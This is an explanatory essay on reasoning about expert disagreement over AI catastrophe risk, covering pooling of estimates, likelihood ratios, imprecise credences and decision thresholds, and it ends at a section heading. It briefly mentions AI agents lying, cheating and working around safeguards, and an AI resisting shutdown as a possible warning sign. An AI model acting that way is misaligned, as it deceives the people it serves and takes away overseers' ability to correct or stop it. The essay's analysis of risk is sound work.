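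The first number can be hard to work out. Elga compares this to being asked how trustworthy Jennifer Lopez is when you have met her but must set aside what the tabloids say. That is easy enough if you remember which impressions came from the tabloids. Someone who learned about AI from friends who all worried about it may have no idea what they would have thought without those friends. Even so, a rough answer is better than leaving listeners to guess.

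When people report one number as though it were the other, listeners count some opinions more than once. Suppose that one researcher's own reasons support 20%, and that three colleagues' own reasons support 1%. The colleagues respect the first researcher and move halfway toward 20% in log-odds, which brings them to 4.8%. A journalist who asks all four for their estimates can then get two very different averages:

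| What the four people report | Estimates | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Own-reasons credences | 20%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.2% |
| The colleagues' all-things-considered credences | 20%, 4.8%, 4.8%, 4.8% | 7.0% |

In the second row, the first researcher's opinion has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly. If the colleagues then hear that the average is 7% and move toward that too, they will be deferring partly to their own earlier deference. Alexander gives this danger as a reason to act on the consensus while leaving your own estimate unchanged.

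The opposite mistake is to give someone who wants advice a credence based only on one's own reasons. An official who hears a risk estimate of "20%" from a safety researcher, or "0.12%" from an optimist, may assume that the expert has already allowed for the other side. Both experts would be more helpful if they also said what they believe after taking the other's view seriously.

A change in someone's estimate is as easy to misread as the estimate itself. One skeptic doubled their estimate during the collaboration just from looking at other people's numbers, but someone who heard only about the doubling might think a powerful new argument had caused it. Another skeptic had been reporting 0.2%, but got about a hundredth of that when they worked through a series of questions about the steps to catastrophe. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because the date was so far away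 and partly because they disliked forecasting zero. They then halved their estimate to 0.1%, still about 50 times what their own calculation implied.

People who keep two numbers can also state one and act on the other. A pessimist who says "6%, all things considered" but votes, donates and plans a career as if the risk were 20% hasn't really moved, and neither has an optimist who concedes 0.5% in conversation but still treats the risk as negligible. The 2023 collaboration asked for only one probability of existential catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the 20% or the 0.12% already reflects the other side's opinion.

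## Whether the disagreement makes the risk low, high or merely uncertain

Many people treat the disagreement itself as the evidence, rather than combining the camps' estimates. Some think the danger must be small, because experts would agree about a real one. Others think it must be serious, because so many qualified people put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Still others think we can learn nothing from estimates this far apart.

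Who is right depends on how probable a lasting split would be if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, compared with how probable it would be if AI is not. If that likelihood ratio is 1/2, someone who puts the risk at 5% should lower their estimate to about 2.6%. If it is 2, they should raise it to about 9.5%, and if it is 1, they should stay at 5%.

Someone who got 5% by averaging the camps' estimates has already counted the experts' opinions, so the only new evidence for them is the camps' failure to converge.

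### What could settle the ratio

Past warnings about new technologies might show whether lasting disagreement is a sign of real danger. Suppose experts still disagreed after 15 years about 60% of the warnings that proved right and 40% of the false alarms. Disagreement lasting that long would then multiply the odds that a danger is real by 1.5. Nobody seems to have compiled the list of warnings needed to calculate the actual figure, and a fair one would be hard to make. People forget warnings that experts dismissed within a year, so the list would include too few of those false alarms. It's also unclear how to classify a danger that people averted. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, and people still argue about whether it was ever serious.

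The experts' disagreement is evidence about the risk only if they would now be seeing different things in a dangerous world than in a safe one. For the most part they wouldn't, because the systems they disagree about don't exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the kind people worry about. This suggests that the disagreement is roughly as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

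### Whether experts would agree about a real danger

People who think the disagreement makes the risk low can best support their view by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers largely agree about how dangerous asteroids are, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should happen. On this view, if AI were as dangerous as pessimists say, the evidence should have persuaded most careful people by now, but months of structured debate persuaded almost nobody.

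Public debate has done no better. In September 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that AI's dangers are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander answered the next month with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and in November Pinker was still separating AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

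Agreement about a real danger can take decades. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach anything like a consensus. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Scientists similarly wait for evidence strong enough to convince people who started with different opinions, which makes their conclusions reliable but slow.

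A simple model shows how much the speed matters. Suppose that experts have argued seriously about AI catastrophe for 15 years, and that agreement arrives at random after an average wait of T years. The chance that they still disagree is then:

e^(−15/T)

That comes to 83% if the average wait is 80 years and 47% if it is 20. The wait might differ between real dangers and false alarms:

| Average wait for a real danger | Average wait for a false alarm | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 5% becomes |
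|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 20 years | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| 80 years | 80 years | 1 | 5% |
| 20 years | 80 years | 0.57 | 2.9% |

Arrhenius is one case, and Cotra could choose it only because he turned out to be right. A false alarm about AI could also last for decades, since nobody can refute a forecast about 2100 until then. The dispute would probably take a long time to settle whether the alarm is true or false, which puts it somewhere near the middle row.

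If AI becomes far more capable and careful people still see no sign of catastrophic danger, their doubts will be stronger evidence of safety than they are today. Cotra thinks scientists might agree about AI much faster than they did about the climate, because each new generation of systems gives them so much to test. The public has already seen thousands of examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

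Optimists also point to the record of past alarms. Shendruk notes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. But people can look back only if humanity has survived, so they would find that every such prediction had failed whether the earlier dangers were trivial or serious. The record of lesser disasters doesn't have this flaw, and it gives some reason to expect that a dramatic warning will prove false. That reason belongs in the starting estimate of 5%, and using it again to interpret the experts' disagreement would count it twice.

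### Whether a risk that experts put at 10% can be negligible

A large share of AI researchers take the risk seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction (Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). In the 2024 results, more than half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Alexander adds that most of them were academics with no ties to AI companies, so a wish to advertise the companies' products can't explain their answers.

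*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger* to argue for taking such a warning seriously. Before the 1986 launch, engineers led by Roger Boisjoly warned that it could end in disaster, but NASA went ahead. The engineers had no large statistical trials to prove their point. But managers often have to decide with only rough, disputed probabilities from experts, since doing nothing is also a choice.

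One objection is that a warning of something terrible enough could then justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to make the deal worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Paul Christiano made a similar point in a Toronto lecture in November 2026. He declined to give a number, but said that whether people put the risk at 5%, 50% or 90%, the danger was plausible enough to prepare for.

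This reasoning does show that the risk isn't negligible. If there is at least a one in ten chance that the researchers who put the risk at 10% are right, the risk is at least 1%. An optimist has no good reason to be more than 90% sure that those researchers are wrong.

The disagreement doesn't show that the risk is high, because estimates of 10% or more probably wouldn't be much rarer in a safe world. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and someone who expects that can easily imagine it going badly. Suppose half of all researchers would put the risk at 10% or more if a catastrophe were coming, and 40% would if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises a credence of 5% to about 6%. The *Challenger* engineers had better grounds for alarm, because they had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, while AI researchers have no earlier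 superintelligence to examine.

Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be wrong to dismiss the people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. But each of their main claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A reader can agree about the direction and still doubt the speed, which matters a great deal for the size of the risk.

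### The chance that an argument is flawed

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for a mistake:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

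Suppose an argument that looks very solid has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning was far greater.

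Such errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can fail because of its theory, its model of the particular problem, or its calculations, so the chance that it is sound is a product:

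P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

If an argument's theory has a 95% chance of being right, its model 90% and its calculations 99% (all invented values), multiplying these gives about 85%. The argument then has about a 15% chance of being flawed, although each part looks quite safe. Arguments about AI rarely involve much calculation, but their theories and models are much less secure than those of physics.

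An optimist at 0.12% might allow a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong and think the risk would be 10% in that case:

0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

Pessimists should make the same correction. The table applies it to both camps, with a 10% risk whenever the argument is flawed:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist's odds divided by optimist's |
|---|---|---|---|
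| None | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 19.5% | 39 |
| 30% | 3.1% | 17% | 6 |

Allowing for a modest chance of error closes much of the gap, almost entirely by raising the optimist's estimate. Ord and colleagues explain that this correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, but hardly affects those in the middle. Someone who put the risk at 95% would therefore have to lower their estimate substantially if they admitted a 30% chance of being wrong.

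The result depends on the 10%, which is a guess. If an optimist thinks the risk would be only 1% even if their reasoning failed, their estimate would rise to only 0.16%. Some skeptics, including the one in the 2023 collaboration who admitted to "hedging up", had made a similar correction before giving their estimates, so correcting those estimates again would be a mistake.

Several arguments for low risk are stronger than one if they can fail separately. Optimists say that the world changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that societies respond to danger. If each argument had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1%. But one surprise, such as AI far more capable than optimists expect, could defeat all three at once.

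### Whether the numbers carry any information

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a good probability estimate comes either from similar past events, as when insurers estimate the risk of a car accident, or from a reliable theory. They say extinction by AI has neither, so forecasters can only guess. The guesses in the 2022 tournament varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave.

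Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record on other questions whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions and you compare their overall scores, you would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing which is better, and about a trillion under another common scoring rule.

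A much quicker check is to look only at the events that a forecaster puts at 1%. If 1% is right, the chance that none of 300 independent events of this kind happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore identify a forecaster whose "1%" events almost never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill at other questions may not carry over to predicting extinction caused by AI, because it is so unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

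Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several low numbers has reason to pick a higher one. They concede that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside. In their view, people who want the state to restrict AI development have to justify the high estimates they rely on.

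That may be a sound rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A jury can rightly acquit someone who is probably guilty. If the numbers carry no information, the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who puts the risk at 5% should keep that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that when nobody can estimate the risk, and it is hard to see a good answer.

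Narayanan and Kapoor's later essays give a more direct reason for calm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between this view and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. These essays add a rival picture of the future to the earlier complaint about numbers. If that picture is right, the risk is probably low, so readers should judge it as they would any other optimistic argument.

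*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical risk estimates with an example. One person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their risk estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The numbers show how differently the two see the world, which a word like "negligible" would hide.

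However, the first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the current estimate, ten times the stated one in a million. This mistake helps the post's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50%

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of knowledge. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says he isn't claiming precision, but uses the figure to convey that several of the most fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, and concludes that the time to pause AI development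 is now.

But not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make it 50% likely. Suppose there are three unresolved questions, and you give each an even chance of turning out well. If a catastrophe requires all three to turn out badly, its probability is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If survival requires all three to turn out well, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%. We are equally ignorant in both cases, so the answer depends on how the questions combine, which is what the two groups in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about.

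Irving has other reasons for his 50% estimate, including his views about what AI would need to be able to do to kill everyone and how people are likely to act. He has worked on the problem for almost a decade, and his considered judgment should count alongside other expert estimates, but the disagreement among experts is not further evidence for it.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

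Experts can be very unsure even when they agree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both sources of uncertainty by asking panelists for a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. The total splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours, another expects 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance within each forecast is 100. The two best guesses are each 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement each account for half of the total variance.

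The real result was almost the same. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. A reader who relies on one expert's range therefore ignores about half of the variance, and about half would remain even if all the experts agreed on a best guess.

These questions were about matters such as AI's use at work and in drug discovery, so the even split may not hold for catastrophe. It would also be hard to measure there, because a forecaster who says "5%" about a yes-or-no event gives only one number, and readers can't tell from it whether the forecast is based on solid evidence or is a guess.

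### Ranges, and measures of ignorance

A person who can't defend any single number can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Someone with a range of 1% to 10% thinks every probability in that range is compatible with the evidence. New evidence moves the whole range, so a likelihood ratio of 2 would change 1% to 10% into about 2% to 18%. Uncertainty about the evidence can also create a range. Someone who starts at 5% and can say only that the expert disagreement has a likelihood ratio between 1/2 and 2 ends up with a range of 2.6% to 9.5%.

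A range reflects how little anyone knows better than a single figure does, but its ends can be just as hard to defend. It may be hard to explain, for example, why one end should be 1% and not 0.5%. The range also can't be too wide. If we took literally the claim that we know nothing about the risk, we could never learn anything about it. Someone who adopts a range of 0% to 100% on those grounds will still have that range after any evidence, however alarming or reassuring, because no likelihood ratio moves either end. No rule for acting on a range could help such a person much.

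In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes measuring ignorance directly. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one of the six sides definitely has one. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. The difference between the two is your ignorance. A probability based only on the sides you have seen would be 1/3.

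An expert on AI can similarly divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance:

Belief = evidence for

Plausibility = evidence for + ignorance

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

Lohn uses invented figures to show that the two groups in the 2023 collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their starting medians of 0.1% and 25% differed by a factor of 250:

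| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this version, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, because the concerned group cited evidence of its own, such as the fate of less intelligent species. But the example shows how flimsy a probability can be, since an extra tenth of a percentage point of evidence for catastrophe would raise the concerned group's figure from 25% to 50%.

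The method has serious problems when it combines experts' views. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and the rest of each expert's 100% is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst chooses. Lohn admits that such rules can produce paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable.

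Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on those rules. Anyone who asks an expert for a probability of catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. If an optimist who puts the probability at 0.12% says there is strong evidence that catastrophe won't happen, a pessimist can ask to see it. If the optimist says there is hardly any evidence either way, they disagree mainly about what to assume without evidence, and another test result from a laboratory is unlikely to help resolve that.

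## Deciding and updating before the disagreement is settled

People have to make decisions about AI while the camps are still arguing. Some of those decisions would be the same whichever camp was right, so nobody needs to wait to make them.

### When the choice depends on who is right

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that chance is. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the measure is worth its price when:

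0.1 × p × 1,000 > 1

That is true whenever p is above 1%. More generally:

threshold = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The outsider's two pooled estimates, 1.7% and 10%, are both above the 1% threshold, so the outsider can support this measure without deciding which pooling rule is better. An optimist with an estimate of 0.12% would oppose it. If the measure cost 5 units, the threshold would be 5%, and the outsider would support it only on the higher estimate.

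| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Optimist (0.12%) | Outsider, log-odds pool (1.7%) | Outsider, linear pool (10%) | Pessimist (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | 25% | No | No | No | No |

The two camps disagree only about measures with thresholds between 0.12% and 20%. Even within that range, many arguments about the exact risk don't affect the decision. For example, someone choosing among these four measures doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

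Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. The skeptic is right about any measure that would be justified even at a risk below 1%, but not about one that would be justified only at a risk of 5% or more. People fight about the more burdensome measures, which take a higher risk to justify.

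People also disagree about the other numbers in the formula. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might put the loss at 10,000 units instead of 1,000. The threshold for the measure that costs 1 unit would then fall to 0.1%, and even the optimist would support it. If the loss stays at 1,000 units, someone who thinks the measure would remove only a hundredth of the risk would raise the threshold to 10%. Views about effectiveness also tend to depend on views about the danger. An optimist may expect governments to act anyway, so that the measure adds little, while an extreme pessimist may think that no available measure would work. And if a measure would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development probably would, no estimate of p can justify it on safety grounds.

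### Acting on a range of probabilities

A person whose credence is a range from 1.7% to 10% has no single number to compare with a 5% threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes several rules for this situation.

One rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. For the measure that costs 5 units, the worst case is a 10% risk. At that risk, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 units and taking the measure has one of 95 (the cost of 5 plus a remaining expected loss of 90), so the rule favours the measure. The chief objection is that the rule is too pessimistic. Someone with a range from 0.12% to 20% would pay up to 20 units for the measure, just like someone sure the risk was 20%, however much of their evidence pointed to the low end.

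The rule doesn't always lead to caution. Suppose a pause in AI development might cost anything from 5 to 50 units. The worst case for pausing is then 50 + 90, or 140 units, so under the rule, development should continue. A milder version of the rule averages the worst and best expected values. In the example with a fixed cost of 5 units, someone who gives them equal weight is in effect using a single estimate of 5.85%, even if they declined to name one.

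Another rule excludes only the options that no probability in the range favours. At 1.7% it is better to do nothing and at 10% it is better to take the 5-unit measure, so the rule allows both. It gives no guidance in just the cases where people want some. It can also exclude a compromise. Suppose a half-size version of the measure costs 3 units and removes a twentieth of the risk:

| Expected loss | If the risk is 1.7% | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 10% |
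|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 17.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Half-size measure | 19.2 | 50.5 | 98 |
| Full measure | 20.3 | 50.0 | 95 |

The rule excludes the half-size measure because it is never the best option, although it is second-best at both ends of the range. A more permissive rule, maximality, would allow it because neither alternative beats it at every probability.

The best-known objection to permissive rules is that they can let you pass up a sure profit when decisions come one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with a coin that might be biased to any degree. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value somewhere between −10 and 15, so a permissive rule lets you turn down A and then turn down B, even though taking both would have guaranteed a profit of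 5. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, concluded that perfectly rational people would always have exact probabilities.

Other philosophers replied that at least one rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in a correction. Even without such a rule, the example would show a problem with how people act on a range, not with having one. In practice, though, a government that considers AI safeguards in spring and AI investment in autumn could find each too uncertain to approve, even if approving both would have left the country better off whichever camp was right.

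It makes sense to check first whether both ends of the range of estimates favour the same option. If they do, the choice can be made without an exact number. If they don't, looking for a cheaper measure will probably achieve more than arguing about decision rules.

### Measures that declared opponents accept

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* offer two of the most sharply opposed pictures of the future of AI. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

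Both sides want developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end. They favour stronger protection for whistleblowers and want governments to build up their own technical expertise. They oppose letting current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on their own. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both also think a secret burst of rapid AI improvement could be catastrophic, so they want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

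Most of these measures are fairly cheap, and many would be useful even if AI catastrophe were impossible. Whistleblowers can expose ordinary fraud, for example, and officials who understand AI can buy it more sensibly. Such side benefits lower the threshold:

threshold = (cost − side benefits) / (share of the risk removed × loss)

If the measure that costs 1 unit also brings 0.9 units of everyday benefits, its threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is low enough for the optimist. If the everyday benefits exceed the cost, the measure is worth taking however small the risk of catastrophe is.

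The statement has only a few authors, and many optimists would reject some of its proposals. It is also quite general, so people who agree that auditors should examine AI systems may still disagree about who appoints the auditors and whether they can stop a release.

The *AI 2027* team still disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people can control AI without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards will help manage AI's effects even if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The team's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project) also rejects the idea that society can label some risks speculative and give them a lower priority. This dispute affects budgets because research on aligning superhuman systems looks essential to the *AI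 2027* team but much less urgent to Narayanan and Kapoor.

The joint statement does not call for a pause, which would have far greater downsides than an audit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives some idea of what people might lose if progress were slower. In the tenth wave of LEAP, in summer 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

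Those gains have to be weighed against the risk of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, which LEAP's experts put at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. An 8-point difference in the chance of losing 800 million people comes to 64 million expected deaths, as many as the gains against the three diseases would prevent in about 56 years at the 2050 rate. But someone who thinks slower progress would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would expect it to prevent 0.8 million deaths, fewer than the gains against the diseases would prevent in one year.

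This comparison is very rough. It leaves out longer lives and economic growth, which favour rapid progress, and it treats the whole difference between two imagined worlds as the effect of a policy. A pause would also delay many benefits without destroying them. The size of the benefits is disputed too, since many LEAP forecasters doubted that new treatments found by AI would do much in the near term against diseases that persist because of poverty and weak health systems. Still, the two estimates of the risk lead to completely different answers, so anyone deciding on a pause has to judge which camp is closer to the truth.

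### Writing down what would change your mind

New evidence could make such decisions easier, but only if people are willing to change their minds. It is easy to decide that a surprising event fits what you already thought. The median expert in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A forecaster could treat this as a warning that dangerous AI is near or as a narrow success at a maths contest. Unless they wrote down beforehand what an early gold would mean, nobody, including them, can tell whether they chose the interpretation to protect their opinion.

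Adversarial collaborations try to prevent this by having each side agree in advance what kinds of data would move it toward the other. A useful note names an event, a deadline and a judge, then gives the chance of the event and the writer's credence in catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for a skeptic at 1%. The event has a 20% chance of happening. The skeptic would go up to 3.37% if it happens and down to 0.41% if it doesn't:

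0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The average matches the skeptic's current credence, as it must if the note is to be consistent.

Writing down the amounts also shows whether it is worth waiting for the answer. A skeptic at 1% is exactly undecided about the measure that costs 1 unit. If they wait, they will pay for it only if the event happens, when it will be worth 3.37 units. The average gain from waiting is:

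0.2 × (3.37 − 1) ≈ 0.47 units

Waiting for an answer before adopting a measure makes sense if the answer is worth more than what is lost by delaying. It is a mistake if the measure will no longer work by the time the answer arrives. If the answer would lower a pessimist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 25% to 23%, they have no reason to wait, because they would adopt the measure either way.

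People can also work out how far they would move if their opponents turned out to be right about the event. The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring this idea under the name "counterpart credences". Take the invented pessimist at 20% who would go to 30% if testers reported a dangerous ability by 2030 and to 10% if they didn't. If the optimist is right that such a report has only a 10% chance, the pessimist should end up on average at:

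0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

The pessimist can therefore say in advance how much ground they expect to give if the optimist is right about the next few years.

The description of the event has to be precise. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a calm person may imagine a trivial case that only technically counts. Their notes would then be about different events. Government action needs to be described with the same care. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and people could later present such a restriction either as proof of danger or as proof that society can handle it.

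Public figures rarely commit themselves this clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it takes over the work of building better AI. This commits them to losing some confidence in their thesis if that happens, but doesn't specify how much.

### Evidence that views do move

Views about AI's importance have moved more than the two camps' views about catastrophe did in 2023. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. A matched group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times:

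| Mean expected level of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved in nine months because both groups moved in the same direction and superforecasters moved further. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These results don't show that either group persuaded the other, since both had watched the same nine months of AI progress.

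Superforecasters also no longer predict later dates than experts do. If most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that general AI exists, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. (General AI here means a system that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.) In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. That tournament had different participants and a different definition, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the current three-year gap is small by comparison.

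Some of the most worried forecasters moved the other way. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. By the time of the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

### Why agreement about capabilities may not be enough

People can agree about how well AI will do on tests and still disagree about what the results mean. The joint statement says that AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped write it, nevertheless expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think the tests are a poor measure of real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the same point about Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level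 AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI.

Experts who agreed about AI's real abilities could still disagree about its consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other experts how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Their long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Economists were also much more uncertain in their forecasts when they assumed rapid progress.

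The same seems to be true of catastrophe. The two camps in the 2023 collaboration already agreed, at 90% and 88%, that AI would probably outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If the entire risk comes from such AI, each group's risk once it exists is:

skeptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

If both camps became certain that powerful AI was coming, they would therefore remain as far apart as before, though this is approximate because it relies on dividing one median by another. To converge, they would need evidence about whether such AI would have dangerous goals and whether people would respond in time. Agreeing on how important AI will be wouldn't settle those questions, since someone who puts AI at level 9 may expect either a golden age or a disaster.

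### What the 2030 results can show

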